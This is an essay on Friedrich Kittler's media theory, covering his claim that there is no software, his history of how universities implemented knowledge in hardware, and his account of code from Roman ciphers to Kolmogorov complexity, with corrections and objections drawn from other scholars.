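# Friedrich Kittler on code, hardware and the implementation of knowledge

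## Who was Friedrich Kittler, and why did he say that there is no software?

Friedrich Kittler (1943–2011) was a German literary scholar and media theorist. He held that the machines a culture uses to store, send and process signs largely determine what its people can know. He first wrote about poems and novels, and later about microprocessors. Two short essays from his later years combine these interests. "On the Implementation of Knowledge" is about how people build knowledge into physical carriers, and "Code" traces code from Roman imperial command to the computer. Both rely on a claim he made in his 1992 essay "There Is No Software", a title most programmers would think plainly false.

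Kittler grew up in Saxony, in what became East Germany. According to *Friedrich Kittler*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Monoskop, an older half-brother who had been a wireless operator in the war built illegal radios from parts of abandoned military aircraft. The family left for the West in 1958. Kittler enrolled at Freiburg in 1963 and stayed for almost 25 years, first as a student of literature and philosophy and then as a teacher. He moved to a chair of German literature at Bochum in 1987 and to a chair in the aesthetics of media at the Humboldt University in Berlin in 1993.

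Kittler made his name with *Discourse Networks 1800/1900*, published in German in 1985. He used the term "discourse network" for the technologies and institutions by which a culture selects, stores and processes data, and he read German literature as one product of such networks. For Kittler, a medium is any system that stores, transmits or processes data. A library stores data, a telegraph line transmits it, and a computer does all three. The Canadian theorist Marshall McLuhan had described media as extensions of man. Kittler rejected this description because he thought that technical media follow their own logic of escalation and leave their users behind.

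"There Is No Software" came out in the *Stanford Literature Review* in spring 1992. Monoskop dates the posting of "On the Implementation of Knowledge" on Nettime, a mailing list for critics of internet culture, to February 1999. *ReadMe!*, a book of selections from the list, reprinted it that year. The e-mail header above the text in the book is dated 7 October 1998 and includes a Humboldt University address, so the text was probably circulating some months before February 1999. Kittler published "Code (or, How You Can Write Something Differently)" in German in the 2003 volume of Ars Electronica, the festival of art and technology in Linz. Tom Morrison, with Florian Cramer, translated it for Fuller's *Software Studies* (2008), a lexicon of short essays on computing terms.

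### From voltages to a word processor

Hardware ordinarily means the physical parts of a computer, and software means programs considered apart from the machine that runs them. Several layers separate a program on the screen from the hardware, and Kittler's argument depends on them.

A computer's lowest layer consists of transistors, tiny switches that hold a wire at a higher or a lower voltage. Engineers label the higher voltage 1 (about five volts on the chips of Kittler's day) and the lower one 0. Certain patterns of ones and zeros, called operation codes or opcodes, each make the processor perform one elementary operation. On the Intel processors of the early personal computers, the pattern 01000000 adds one to the number in a storage cell named AX. These patterns are hard to remember, so programmers write INC AX instead, in assembler, a language that follows the opcodes almost one for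 one. In a high-level language such as C, the same step might read x = x + 1, with no mention of AX or any processor, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for the processor. An application such as a word processor consists of a great many of these steps.

Kittler compares all this with a machine that exists only on paper. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described a device with an endless tape divided into squares, each blank or marked with one symbol from a finite list. The device reads one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For every combination of state and symbol, a fixed table determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. For example, a machine with two rules can add one to a number written as a row of strokes. It moves right past each stroke, and when it reaches a blank,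 it writes a stroke and stops. Turing also showed that a single universal machine can do whatever any other such machine does if the other machine's table is written on its tape as symbols. A computer that runs many programs approximates this universal machine, but its memory is finite.

Most mathematicians accept the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation a person could do by fixed rules. Kittler often writes as though Turing had proved it. He mainly argues against a stronger, physical version, that a Turing machine could also compute whatever happens in nature. If that were true, he says, nature would be a universal Turing machine, and what a machine is made of would no longer matter.

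### The argument of 1992

In *There Is No Software*, Kittler starts with the tools on his desk, an IBM computer running Microsoft's operating system DOS and the word processor WordPerfect. When the user types WP and presses Enter, WordPerfect starts. Kittler enjoys that typing these letters carries out what they name, which was never true of grand old words like "Mind".

But WordPerfect cannot run on its own. DOS scans the keyboard, finds the file, copies it into working memory, turns its relative addresses into absolute ones and hands over control. DOS relies on the BIOS, a set of elementary routines for input and output, and none of this could begin without the start-up functions that the manufacturer burnt permanently into silicon. The chain ends in a physical event, the reset, which turns a million idle transistors into a pattern of electrical differences. On Kittler's account, every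 command in any program comes down in the same way to "signifiers of voltage differences".

Kittler then concludes that there is no software, with a condition that the title leaves out. If every meaning can be broken down into strings of letters that a machine shuffles by their form alone, the word "software" refers to nothing. But he adds that this would be true only if everyday language did not surround computers. People want names, manuals and screens, and companies want something to sell. So software does exist in a sense, as a way of talking that supports a large market, but Kittler denies that it exists as a "machine-independent faculty".

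Because the machine does so much out of sight, Kittler wonders whether anyone still writes. In the early 1970s Intel's engineers drew the plan of the company's first microprocessor, the 4004, on about a dozen square metres of paper, showing some two thousand transistors and all their connections. Machines then shrank the drawing and inscribed it in silicon for a Japanese maker of desk calculators. Kittler suggests that this may have been the last historical act of writing. Later chips were too complex to draw, so engineers used existing computers to lay out the next ones, and whatever people type now passes through inscriptions that read and write by themselves. His date is slightly too early, since he adds that the later 8086, which reached the market in 1978, took 64 square metres of paper, but he is right that chip design moved from paper to computers.

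Kittler is angry that software hides the machine from its users. Programming manuals warn readers off assembler, and a handbook recommends the BIOS because it hides the details of the hardware. Graphic interfaces hide the whole machine, and protection built into newer processors keeps "untrusted programs" away from the core of the operating system. Kittler compares the layers of programming languages to a one-way function in cryptography, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to undo. The comparison is loose, because a disassembler can turn a compiled program back into assembler within seconds. It cannot restore the programmer's names, comments and design, but recovering them takes patience and skill more than enormous amounts of computing time. Licences do at least as much as mathematics to keep programs closed, as Kittler partly admits when he says that the software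 industry insists on ownership all the more because its product has no independent existence.

For support he cites Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which in 1985 classed programs as material things. By his report, the court reasoned that no program could run without electrical charges in a circuit. (Kittler files the ruling under criminal law, but the docket number in his note to the online version of *There is No Software* belongs to a civil panel.)

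Kittler ends the essay with physics. In 1937 the American engineer Claude Shannon showed that telegraph relays can carry out all of Boolean algebra, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Two switches in series pass current only if both are closed, which gives "and"; two in parallel pass it if either is closed, which gives "or". A builder can therefore produce any logical operation by wiring the same few kinds of switch differently. Kittler infers that programmability is a property of hardware, and he takes from the computer scientist Michael Conrad the idea that it involves a trade-off.

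In a programmable machine, each switch must be isolated so that it behaves the same way whatever its neighbours are doing. Silicon suits this purpose because its oxide insulates almost perfectly, so transistors on one chip barely disturb one another electrically even though they share a temperature. Among *n* parts that all affect each other, there are about *n*² possible interactions, or a million million for a million transistors. A programmable chip uses few of these, and its designers treat the rest, such as electrons that diffuse or tunnel between cells, as noise. Waves, weather and living bodies have no such insulation, and Kittler concludes that only non-programmable machines, "sheer hardware", could keep up with them.

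That last step is too quick. Weather services forecast every day on programmable computers, and Conrad's argument, as Kittler reports it, shows that programmability reduces efficiency, not that it makes such computation impossible. Kittler is also shaky on the mathematics of continuous quantities. In a note he says he cannot see how Turing could call the computable numbers countable, meaning that they can be listed one after another, and still include pi. There is no contradiction, because a number is computable if some finite table of rules produces its digits, pi has such a table, and all the finite tables can be listed. The full set of real numbers, meaning all the points on a continuous line, cannot be.

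### One program, many machines

The obvious objection to Kittler comes from Turing's universal machine. The same program can run on an Intel chip, on a chip of very different design or, very slowly, with pencil and paper. The voltages in the two chips will have little in common, and working on paper involves no voltages at all. Something still stays the same in all three cases, and people ordinarily call it "software".

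Kittler could answer that the sameness is perfect only for a machine with endless tape and unlimited time. In practice, DOS reads only eight letters of a file name, and successive generations of processors are incompatible with one another. His better evidence is a passage he quotes from the physicist Brosl Hasslacher, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, about simulating continuous processes. People must chop such a process into steps, and the limits of the machine largely determine the binary form that results. For instance, a binary fraction cannot express one tenth exactly, so the computer rounds it, and another computer may round at a different digit. In a chaotic system such as the weather, that discrepancy can grow until two runs of the same source code give different forecasts for next month because of the hardware.

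This is a good reply, but it shows only that every program needs some machine and may be shaped by it, not that there is no software. A novel also needs paper, a screen or somebody's memory, and nobody concludes that there are no novels. Kittler was more careful in *On the Implementation of Knowledge*, where he described software as a logical abstraction that disregards the time and space of machines "in theory—but only in theory". On this view, software is an idealisation that can fail, though engineers work hard to keep it true.

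It did fail in a case described in *Language in the Other Software*, Chandler McWilliams's article in Aceti and Penny's *DAC09* (2012), a collection on digital art and culture. The researcher Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution, breeding from the best configurations over many generations, to make a chip with reconfigurable wiring tell two tones apart. The successful circuit exploited physical irregularities in that particular chip, so the same configuration might not work on a second one. Thompson had come close to the sheer hardware that Kittler was asking for.

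### The missing programmer

McWilliams draws a different lesson from the experiment. Thompson still had to decide what the circuit was for and write the procedure that selected it. Kittler's account leaves out the person who sets goals and describes a process. In an earlier version, *The Other Software*, McWilliams argues that because Kittler omits the programmer, he can only interpret the layers between WordPerfect and the voltages as concealment that serves intellectual property.

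The layers also help programmers. Nobody can hold a large program in mind at once, so programmers divide it into parts and trust each part to behave as described, without thinking about how it works inside. McWilliams adds that code also runs, slowly and imprecisely, in the programmer's head, since knowing what a line will do requires having simulated it. Variable names show how much of a program is written for human readers. The program works identically whether a quantity is called "x" or "unpaid_rent", but the second name makes the code easier for the next person to understand.

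Kittler has a partial answer. A useful layer can still hide things, and McWilliams grants that such layers can leave users at the mercy of designers, especially when the source code is unavailable. Simulating a program in one's head is also different from executing it, since programs contain errors because the machine does something other than what the programmer pictured.

Kittler has a harder time answering the objection that voltages are the wrong level of description for most of what people want to know. McWilliams says that a virus that wrecks an economy, a protein simulation that finds a cure and a game of Minesweeper would all count as the same thing, voltages in silicon. That goes too far, because the patterns of voltage differ. But two copies of one virus, compiled for two kinds of processor, do the same damage for the same reason, and a list of voltages would not show this. To see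 it, one has to describe the procedure, and a procedure described apart from its machine is what people mean by software.

Kittler was familiar with all this as a programmer. He bought his first personal computer in 1989, years after *Discourse Networks*, and in Berlin he taught C and later assembler alongside his other courses. Markus Krajewski, a former student who contributed to the journal issue *Friedrich Kittler* (2011), remembers that Kittler expected real computer literacy and never treated hardware simply as a metaphor. Kittler wrote programs for fractals, for the statistics of letter and word sequences and for computer graphics, often with C for the interface and assembler for the mathematics. One file from 1998 uses 56 lines of assembler to compute a formula that goes back to the mathematician Leonhard Euler. Above the code, Kittler typed the equation in ordinary notation as a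 comment, which the machine skips.

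## What does it mean to implement knowledge in hardware?

The equation in Kittler's comment describes a calculation, and the assembler beneath it carries one out. *On the Implementation of Knowledge* is about this difference, and in it Kittler writes that "no description of a machine sets the machine into motion." Implementing knowledge means building it into something that acts on it, whether or not anyone understands it. Kittler likes the word's Scottish history, in which implementing meant both making a thing into a tool and completing it or putting it to use. He says that when people implement a plan, it becomes effective but also falls silent.

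This creates a problem for his subtitle, "Toward a Theory of Hardware". A theory consists of sentences, so on Kittler's view it turns whatever it describes into software. He concludes that nobody can produce a general theory of hardware. That doesn't follow, because a theory of hardware can still be good without being hardware itself. But the conclusion gives Kittler a reason to write a history instead, about the equipment universities have used to store, copy and send what they know.

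Kittler never defines knowledge, but in practice he counts as knowledge anything people can store, pass on to the next generation or use. He rejects the idea that knowledge is "the immaterial act of a subject", calling that idea "the software of a wetware". Wetware is his unflattering name for what remains of human beings once computers have exposed their mistakes.

### A university with its own post

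Plato's Academy had love between teacher and pupil and needed little equipment. Kittler borrows Nietzsche's joke that there would have been no Platonic philosophy without the beautiful young men of Athens. The medieval university relied on writing, and so on the page, which Kittler calls an "Arabic import" (he presumably means paper, which reached Europe through the Arab world). Cassiodorus, a sixth-century Roman statesman who founded a monastery, taught that every stroke of a scribe's quill wounded Satan, and Kittler adds that this held even if the scribe did not understand the words.

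On Kittler's account, a medieval university owned a complete media system. Lecturers directed writing rooms that copied old books, a library stored the copies, and a university postal service carried letters between scholars. Lectures were also part of the copying. As Friesen explains in *A Brief History of the Lecture* (2014), to lecture meant to read aloud, and many students took down the full text from dictation. Students who could not buy a book could make their own copy this way. A university could fine a lecturer who strayed from the book.

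Kittler says that the students were monks, but many were other kinds of clerics, and some were laymen. In Paris and Bologna, much of the copying also took place outside the university, in the shops of stationers who hired out approved texts in loose sections so that several scribes could copy one book at once. These corrections hardly weaken his argument, since the stationers' system was even more like a machine than a writing room was.

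Only the library survived. The university post merged with the state posts of Emperor Maximilian and his rivals. Kittler blames this on the vanity of scholars, who were too proud of their literacy to hide it. Europe's butchers, who he says ran the largest and fastest postal network of the time, told the courts that they could not read or write, and they kept their post for much longer. He also claims that the repeated bans on the butchers' post helped to start the Thirty Years War. Historians usually begin that war with a revolt in Bohemia over religion and Habsburg rule, and don't include the butchers' post among its causes.

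Printing put an end to the writing rooms. Kittler claims that Gutenberg wanted to make books more beautiful, not more numerous. But the first presses in Mainz also printed indulgences, forms of pardon with a blank space for the buyer's name, which were meant to be produced in large numbers. Universities gradually came under state control and produced "writers, readers and bureaucrats" instead of books.

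Print also made a new kind of knowledge possible. Every copy of a book now had the same page numbers and the same drawings next to the same explanations, so engineers could build on a predecessor's work without having been his apprentice. The philosopher and librarian Leibniz ordered authors and titles alphabetically, after which readers could look up a book by something like an address.

Photography and the phonograph went further towards implementation, because light and a vibrating needle make the record without a skilled hand. But they lost the addresses, so nobody can skim a reel of film or a gramophone record the way a scholar skims a book. Kittler says that implementing knowledge of images and sounds therefore led to "boundless ignorance".

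### One and one

In Kittler's history, the computer stores data at numbered addresses, as a library does, and transforms them without human involvement, as the gramophone and other older technical media did. A digital photograph, for example, is a long list of numbers. A program can find the number that gives the brightness of a single point and double it. It can also search ten thousand photographs for the darkest, a task that would have required a person to look through them if they were on celluloid.

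Kittler also thinks that the chip has closed the gap between a drawing and the thing it depicts. An engineer can draw a perpetual-motion machine in a book, and readers will discover that it is impossible only when they try to build it. The design files for a chip include the limits of its parts and even the manufacturing steps, and the finished chip is itself a kind of drawing in layers of silicon and silicon dioxide. Computing capacity also doubles every eighteen months, whereas living things took millions of years to produce a mutation and cultures took centuries to produce a new storage medium.

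Kittler's essay contains no worked circuit, but a half-adder can serve as an example. It adds two binary digits with two logic gates. An "and" gate produces the carry, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. An "exclusive or" gate produces the sum digit, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

| First digit | Second digit | Carry ("and") | Sum ("exclusive or") | Result in ordinary numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
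| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The last row works like carrying in ordinary arithmetic, because one and one make 10, which is two in binary. Two half-adders and an "or" gate can also take in a carry from the column to the right, and a chain of such units adds numbers of any fixed length. Nobody has to know arithmetic while the circuit runs, because the four rows that a child once had to learn are built into the wiring.

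The circuit adds its two inputs only under the convention that the higher voltage is 1 and the lower one is 0. Engineers could just as well have agreed on the reverse. Two inputs of 0 would then be two high voltages. The "and" gate would output a high voltage, which would count as 0, and the other gate would output a low one, which would count as 1. The result would be 01, or one. In the same way, 0 and 1 would give two, and 1 and 1 would give three. The same circuit would compute the sum of its inputs plus one.

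So the half-adder contains knowledge of addition only together with a convention for reading it. Kittler could reply that the convention is implemented too, in the circuits that turn voltages into figures on a screen and in the training of the engineers who designed them. I think he would be right, but then the knowledge is held in a much larger system than a chip, and part of that system is human brains.

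### Only what can be switched

Monoskop attributes to Kittler the dictum *Nur was schaltbar ist, ist überhaupt*, roughly "only what can be switched exists at all". On a mild reading, a digital machine can handle only what has been put into the form of on and off. On a strong reading, whatever cannot be put into that form does not really exist, at least under present technical conditions. The half-adder fits the dictum well, because the table above contains everything its user needs to know.

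The chip that Adrian Thompson configured by artificial evolution does not fit this description at all. At the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s, Thompson used a ten-by-ten corner of cells on a reconfigurable chip. He wanted it to give one steady output for a 1-kilohertz tone and another for a 10-kilohertz tone. He supplied no clock, the regular pulse that keeps ordinary digital circuits in step. A string of 1,800 bits set the wiring. His system started with fifty random strings, loaded each into the real chip, played it the tones and measured the output. It then bred the next fifty strings from the better ones, with small random changes. After several thousand generations, the chip told the tones apart almost perfectly.

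Thompson then held cells at fixed values to see which ones mattered. Most did not, but the circuit did worse when he froze a few cells that had no wired connection to the output. These cells must have been influencing their neighbours by some route that a wiring diagram does not show. The circuit also performed somewhat worse when he loaded the same bits into another region of the same chip, and it was unreliable on other chips of the same model.

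Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, had a stranger result in 2002. They were trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. One of their successful circuits had instead become a radio, amplifying signals from nearby computers rather than producing its own wave.

Sheer hardware of this kind counts against the strong reading of Kittler's dictum, because parts of Thompson's circuit that nobody could describe as switches still contributed to how it behaved. The experiments also show that portability has to be selected for. Thompson later bred circuits that worked on several chips at different temperatures, but he had to test each candidate under those conditions, since nothing in the earlier test favored designs that would work on another chip. Chip makers make a similar effort when they hold their products to tight tolerances, which lets programmers ignore the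 differences between chips.

### Who may use it, and who can still read it

In the later part of *On the Implementation of Knowledge*, Kittler discusses what this means for universities. He sees the internet as the return of the university post, now carrying bits between computers instead of letters between scholars. (He repeats the story that the Pentagon linked universities to prepare for a nuclear attack. The people who ran the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, mainly wanted to share expensive computers.) But the old faculties never had a place for engineers, who went to academies, military schools and technical colleges instead. In Germany, the mathematician Felix Klein, a gifted organiser, kept science and engineering from separating entirely.

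Computers now give scholars of culture and scientists a common medium, and Kittler wants each group to learn from the other. He thinks scholars of culture should learn to calculate and let algorithms and data structures guide their research, rather than use the computer only as "a better kind of typewriter". He also wants scientists to learn to remember. Large quantities of data are already unreadable, he points out, because the computers that wrote them no longer run. He would like old machines to be protected like endangered species.

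The most practical part of the essay follows directly from Kittler's idea of implementation. If knowledge is partly in the machine, throwing away the machine can destroy that knowledge, even if every bit on the tape survives. He does not discuss one solution, which is to write a program that imitates the old computer on a new one, as hobbyists were already doing for video games in the 1990s. This works well because a procedure can move from one machine to another, which Kittler liked to doubt.

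He also wants knowledge to stay open. "Knowledge can exist without the copyright," he writes. He complains that companies patent procedures in genetics and computing, and that the Pentagon keeps the fastest algorithm for prime numbers secret, after four centuries of free mathematics. His source for the secret algorithm is a 1992 textbook, and such a secret is hard to check. He traces these restrictions to Goethe, who in 1825 asked the assembly of the German states to protect the income from his works. But copyright law began earlier, since Britain had passed a copyright statute in 1710. In July 1999 Kittler returned to the subject in a Berlin lecture that Monoskop lists as "Science as Open Source Process".

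Kittler expected hardware, and only hardware, to get rid of copyright one day. Copying did become almost free, but manufacturers have since built copy protection into players, screens and processors that won't work without the right key. Copy protection is also knowledge implemented in hardware, and the same chips can be used to copy works or to prevent copying.

### Three hundred years of dictation

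The failed forecast relates to a wider complaint about German media theory. Anthony Enns, who translated Kittler's lectures on optical media, notes that critics have often accused the field of ignoring content and reception and of promoting technological determinism, the view that machines determine how a society develops. Kittler calls computer technology "an inevitability" and dismisses people who think of it as a tool.

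The history of the lecture is a good test of Kittler's theory because the prediction is fairly clear. If lecturers dictated because books were scarce, dictation should have faded once printers had made books plentiful. Friesen finds that it lasted about another three hundred years. In 1642 the Jesuits at Ingolstadt still planned to give half of each philosophy lecture to dictation and half to commentary. Governments began to ban the practice only in the eighteenth century, and in the 1790s Johann Gottlieb Fichte became one of the first German professors to lecture officially without a set text. Friesen argues that people still thought of knowledge as residing in authoritative books, and that dictation suited this belief long after it had stopped being useful for making copies.

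Kittler knew about such delays. He mentions French monks who searched all three hundred copies of their first printed missal for copying mistakes, as though a different scribe had written each one, and he enjoys Fichte's mockery of professors who recited what their students could read for themselves. He calls such habits anachronistic. That is fair for a monastery still getting used to its first printed book, but harder to justify for a delay of three centuries. If every delay counts as an anachronism, no historical evidence could ever disprove the theory.

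Kittler has a better reply, which is that hardware sets the conditions for a change but not its timing. Printing made it possible for universities to stop dictating, but whether and when each one stopped depended on other things. The philosopher Sybille Krämer's reading fits this reply. She argues that media matter to Kittler above all because they let people manipulate time. A recorded sound, unlike a living voice, can be slowed down, repeated or played backwards. On this reading, Kittler is describing what media enable people to do, without claiming that they must do it.

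Friesen and Darryl Cressman also accept a good deal of Kittler's view in their response to "Universities: Wet, Hard, Soft, and Harder", his longer history of the university from 2004. Friesen, summarising the paper in *Media Theory, Education and the University*, agrees that media "indelibly" shape the university. He and Cressman want to add a closer account of teaching in each period, including how people have organised and pictured a curriculum. They call Kittler's diagnosis of the present university controversial, but their paper, at least in outline, amends his account more than it rebuts it.

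Kittler's evidence supports the weaker claim about conditions. His history is full of people making choices, from the emperors who absorbed the university postal system to Klein in Göttingen. He also ends *On the Implementation of Knowledge* with people, writing that what will count about the legacy of the age is "who set up which hardware when". Below this he dedicated the paper to David Hauptmann, the system administrator of his chair, whom the Berlin Senate had laid off.

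## Why does Kittler connect code with command?

"On the Implementation of Knowledge" describes a postal service that universities owned and then lost. In the "Code" essay, the post belongs to the Roman emperor and carries his orders. Kittler gave the essay as a talk at the 2003 festival in Linz, and Ars Electronica's *The Meaning of Code* billed it as an attempt to define the term. He starts with a broad definition and ends with a much narrower one, which excludes much of the history he tells in between.

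In the German text, *Code oder wie sich etwas anders schreiben lässt*, Kittler takes his broad definition of code from the computer scientist Wolfgang Coy. Coding maps the finite set of signs in an alphabet to a suitable sequence of signals. A telegraph operator who taps one dot for E is coding. Kittler concludes that codes are not peculiar to computers or genetics, since every technology for sending messages uses signals. He also thinks codes required a true alphabet and a developed system for sending messages.

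Kittler's claim that coding requires an alphabet is doubtful. To a mathematician, an alphabet is any finite set of symbols, and Coy presumably meant that. Kittler means letters that stand for the sounds of a language, above all the Greek letters, which include vowels. But nineteenth-century Chinese telegraphers gave each of several thousand characters a four-digit number and sent the numbers, which is coding by Coy's definition.

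According to Kittler, the Greeks had the alphabet but lacked the messaging system, so they left only scattered allusions to secret writing. This understates what they wrote on the subject. Around 360 BC Aeneas Tacticus wrote what History of Information's *Aeneas Tacticus Describes Methods of Encoding Messages* calls the first extensive guide to securing military communications. Two centuries later Polybius described a grid that gave each letter a row number and a column number from one to five. A signaller could show the two numbers with torches, and a watcher on the next hill could read off the letter. Kittler could fairly answer that the Greeks still lacked a permanent network of roads and riders.

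### Letters and orders in Rome

Julius Caesar wrote D for A, E for B and so on through the alphabet. Kittler calls this a shift of four places, but it is three. The slip doesn't affect his argument and probably comes from his source, since Suetonius, in *The Life of Julius Caesar*, calls D the fourth letter, counting A as the first. Suetonius reports in *The Life of Augustus* that Augustus moved each letter by only one place and wrote AA for X, the last letter of his alphabet. Kittler thinks Augustus did this because he lacked the mathematical insight to treat the alphabet as a circle and go back to A.

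Kittler then notes that the word *imperium* meant both a command and its effect, the empire. He argues that command, code and communications came together under the empire, not the Republic. He finds the same combination in the Pentagon's formula "Command, Control, Communications, Intelligence", to which the military later added computers.

The Roman evidence for this is thin. Suetonius says that Caesar used the cipher in letters to intimates about private affairs. According to *Ancient Cybersecurity II*, a 2021 article in the classics journal *Antigone*, Caesar never mentions the cipher in his surviving works, and the only descriptions come from three writers of the second century AD. Taken together, their accounts also have him using it with his generals. In *The Gallic War*, Caesar describes sending a secret military letter, but he wrote it in Greek characters. He also died before Rome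 had an emperor, and the consuls of the Republic already held *imperium*, their legal power to command.

The post fits Kittler's case better, though not perfectly. Suetonius writes that Augustus stationed runners, and later carriages, along the military roads to hear sooner what was happening in the provinces. On this account, the system was built at least as much for incoming news as for outgoing orders. Kittler notes that Augustus also dated his orders and letters to the hour, so commands certainly travelled by the same roads, but neither Kittler nor Suetonius shows that they were in cipher.

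Kittler's account of the *codex* is better supported. The word meant a block of wood, then a bound book, and finally a book of laws. For centuries emperors had sent letters and edicts, often to settle a single case. In the fifth and sixth centuries, officials under Theodosius II and Justinian collected these into codes, and an answer to one governor could become a rule for everybody. Kittler describes this as a change from transmitting messages to storing data.

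### From zero to the telegraph

Few people today associate the word "code" with Justinian. Kittler's explanation is that from the late Middle Ages people called secret writing of Caesar's kind "cipher", from the Arabic *sifr*, "the empty", which also gave Europe its zero. A code, by contrast, was a list of harmless words that stood for secret ones. Cryptographers still make this distinction. Kittler thinks the new numerals mattered because the Greeks had used letters as numbers, whereas Europeans now had separate signs for sounds and quantities and could translate between them.

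His first example is the fifteenth-century architect Leon Battista Alberti, who saw how to defeat codebreaking by letter counts. The name ANNA, in the modern 26-letter alphabet, illustrates the problem and a solution.

| Method | 1st letter | 2nd letter | 3rd letter | 4th letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | A | N | N | A |
| Caesar's fixed shift of three | D | Q | Q | D |
| A shift that starts at one and grows by one | B | P | Q | E |

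With the fixed shift, both As become D and both Ns become Q. In a long English message E would always become H, so an eavesdropper could find the most frequent letter, guess that it stands for E and work out the shift. With the growing shift, A becomes B in one place and E in another. Over 26 places, each letter of the alphabet stands once for A, once for B and so on, so all the letters in the coded message appear about equally often. The method is still far from safe, because the 1st, 27th and 53rd letters all have the same shift. A codebreaker who collects every 26th letter only has to solve Caesar's cipher.

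Kittler credits the growing shift to Alberti, but Alberti used two brass rings, one turning inside the other, and moved the inner ring only after every three or four words. A capital letter in the message marked the new position. Stefano Selleri quotes the Latin in URSI's *The Radio Science Bulletin* (2020). The textbook chapter *Rise of the West* explains that it was the German abbot Johannes Trithemius who changed the alphabet with every letter, in a book printed in 1518. This barely weakens Kittler's argument, because Alberti did invent the principle of changing alphabets within a message.

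Kittler makes a more serious mistake when he claims that modern cryptology could not have existed without Gutenberg. He relies on Alberti's remark that a printer's type case shows how often each letter occurs. But Selleri notes that in the ninth century the Arab scholar al-Kindi had already explained how to break ciphers by counting letters, some six hundred years before Alberti and without a printing press. Alberti also combined the two methods that Kittler keeps apart. He listed 336 groups of digits that could stand for whole phrases, then enciphered the digits with his disk.

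A century after Alberti, François Viète deciphered dispatches for Henri IV of France and founded modern algebra. He used vowels for unknown quantities and consonants for known ones, so one line could express a whole class of problems. Kittler sees programmers doing the same with their variables, and he concedes in passing that they use the equals sign more or less correctly. He could have made much more of the equals sign. Read as an equation, x = x + 1 has no solution. In the language C, it is a command to take the number stored under x, add one and put the result back, so this example connects code with command without any appeal to Latin.

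Kittler argues that modernity begins with Napoleon. From 1794 an optical telegraph carried coded messages to the French armies, and a single new law book replaced a mass of inherited laws and privileges. Kittler dates the Code Napoléon to 1806, but it took effect in 1804 as the civil code and received Napoleon's name in 1807. The revolutionary government also built the first telegraph line while Napoleon was still a young officer. The parallel still holds after both corrections, because the French state did acquire a fast channel for orders and a uniform civil law within about ten years.

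Samuel Morse is supposed to have visited a New York printing house in 1838 to learn from the type case which letters were most common. (Others credit his partner Alfred Vail.) The frequent E became a single dot, and the rare Q became dash, dash, dot, dash. Kittler calls this the first script optimised on technical grounds, without regard to meaning. Telegrams were expensive, so businesses bought code books in which a single word could replace a whole phrase, such as "we cannot ship before Monday". Kittler says these books are why people now say "encode" and "decode" where they once said "encipher" and "decipher".

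### Short programs and long outputs

Kittler moves directly from the code books to the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. Kittler writes that code is bad if it is longer than its output and elegant if it is much shorter. For white noise, the code and its output have the same length.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then stops. In symbols,

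K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x },

where x is the string, p is a program and U is a fixed programming language. A different language changes the result by at most a constant, because a programmer can always add a translator from one to the other.

The 18-character Python line print("01"*500000) produces a million digits that repeat 01 from beginning to end. A million digits from coin tosses almost certainly have no pattern to exploit, so a program that produces them has to contain the digits themselves and is about as long as the string. Most strings have no much shorter program because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten binary digits shorter than itself.

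Kittler suggests that the practice of shortening telegrams to save money turned into mathematical rigour, but the two kinds of shortening work differently. A merchant can send a single word only because the recipient owns the same thick codebook. Kolmogorov's measure would include the length of that book, unless the book were already part of the language. The measure also ignores time, so a program that scores as very short might run for a thousand years before it finished, and few programmers would call such a program elegant.

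Short programs with endless output also help explain Turing's computable numbers, such as pi. Kittler values Turing's result because engineers had relied on endlessly long numbers since Viète's time without being able to write them out in full.

Kittler writes that from spring 1941 Turing's "proto-computers" broke the secret codes of the German forces, which, to their misfortune, still relied on Alberti's method. Coyne (2019), in *no interpreter required*, likewise puts the German Enigma machine in Alberti's family of ciphers, although its rotor moved after every letter, as in Trithemius's scheme. The date fits the naval messages, which the British began to read regularly that year. "Proto-computers" is a generous term for the machines Turing helped to design, called bombes, because they could not be programmed for other work. Codebreakers guessed a stretch of the original German, and the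 bombe ran through the possible rotor positions and rejected those that contradicted the guess. Polish mathematicians had been breaking earlier versions of Enigma since the 1930s.

Kittler stresses that computers broke ciphers before they forecast the weather or decoded genomes. He quotes Turing's later comparison between a codebreaker and a physicist, in which the intercepted messages correspond to the physicist's evidence, the cipher system to the laws of nature, and the day's key to the constants that physicists must measure. But Turing added that a machine with separate, countable states handles cryptography easily and physics much less easily. Kittler takes that reservation seriously and leaves open whether everything in the world can be coded.

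### Which codes deserve the name

Near the end of the essay, Kittler criticizes the popularity of the concept of code, which he calls as inflated as it is questionable. He accuses large research institutions of claiming that everything "from the virus to the Big Bang" is code because they profit from the claim. On DNA, he cites the historian of science Lily Kay and warns against using code as a metaphor where nobody can find a one-to-one correspondence between material elements and units of information.

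The table that biologists call the genetic code is a fair test of this warning. Cells build proteins by matching triplets of DNA letters, through an RNA copy, to amino acids. There are 64 triplets and only twenty standard amino acids, so several triplets often match the same amino acid, and six match leucine. The table is not one-to-one, but it maps a finite set of signs into a sequence, which is all Coy's definition requires. Kittler can exclude it only by tightening the definition. The warning works better against the broader idea that DNA is a complete program for an organism.

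He does tighten it. Only alphabets in the sense of modern mathematics should count as codes, he says, meaning one-to-one, countable and preferably short sequences of symbols that can multiply without limit because they have a grammar. One of his examples is Backus–Naur form, a notation for the grammar of programming languages. In it, a whole number might have this rule:

number ::= digit | digit number

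A numeral is either one digit or a digit followed by another numeral. Anyone can use this rule and a list of the ten digits to generate 7, 47, 2047 and every longer numeral.

Caesar's cipher does not meet Kittler's new restriction, because although it is one-to-one, it has no grammar and generates nothing. A Roman law book and a merchant's code book don't meet it either. If Kittler means the restriction literally, most of his essay is about things that are not codes.

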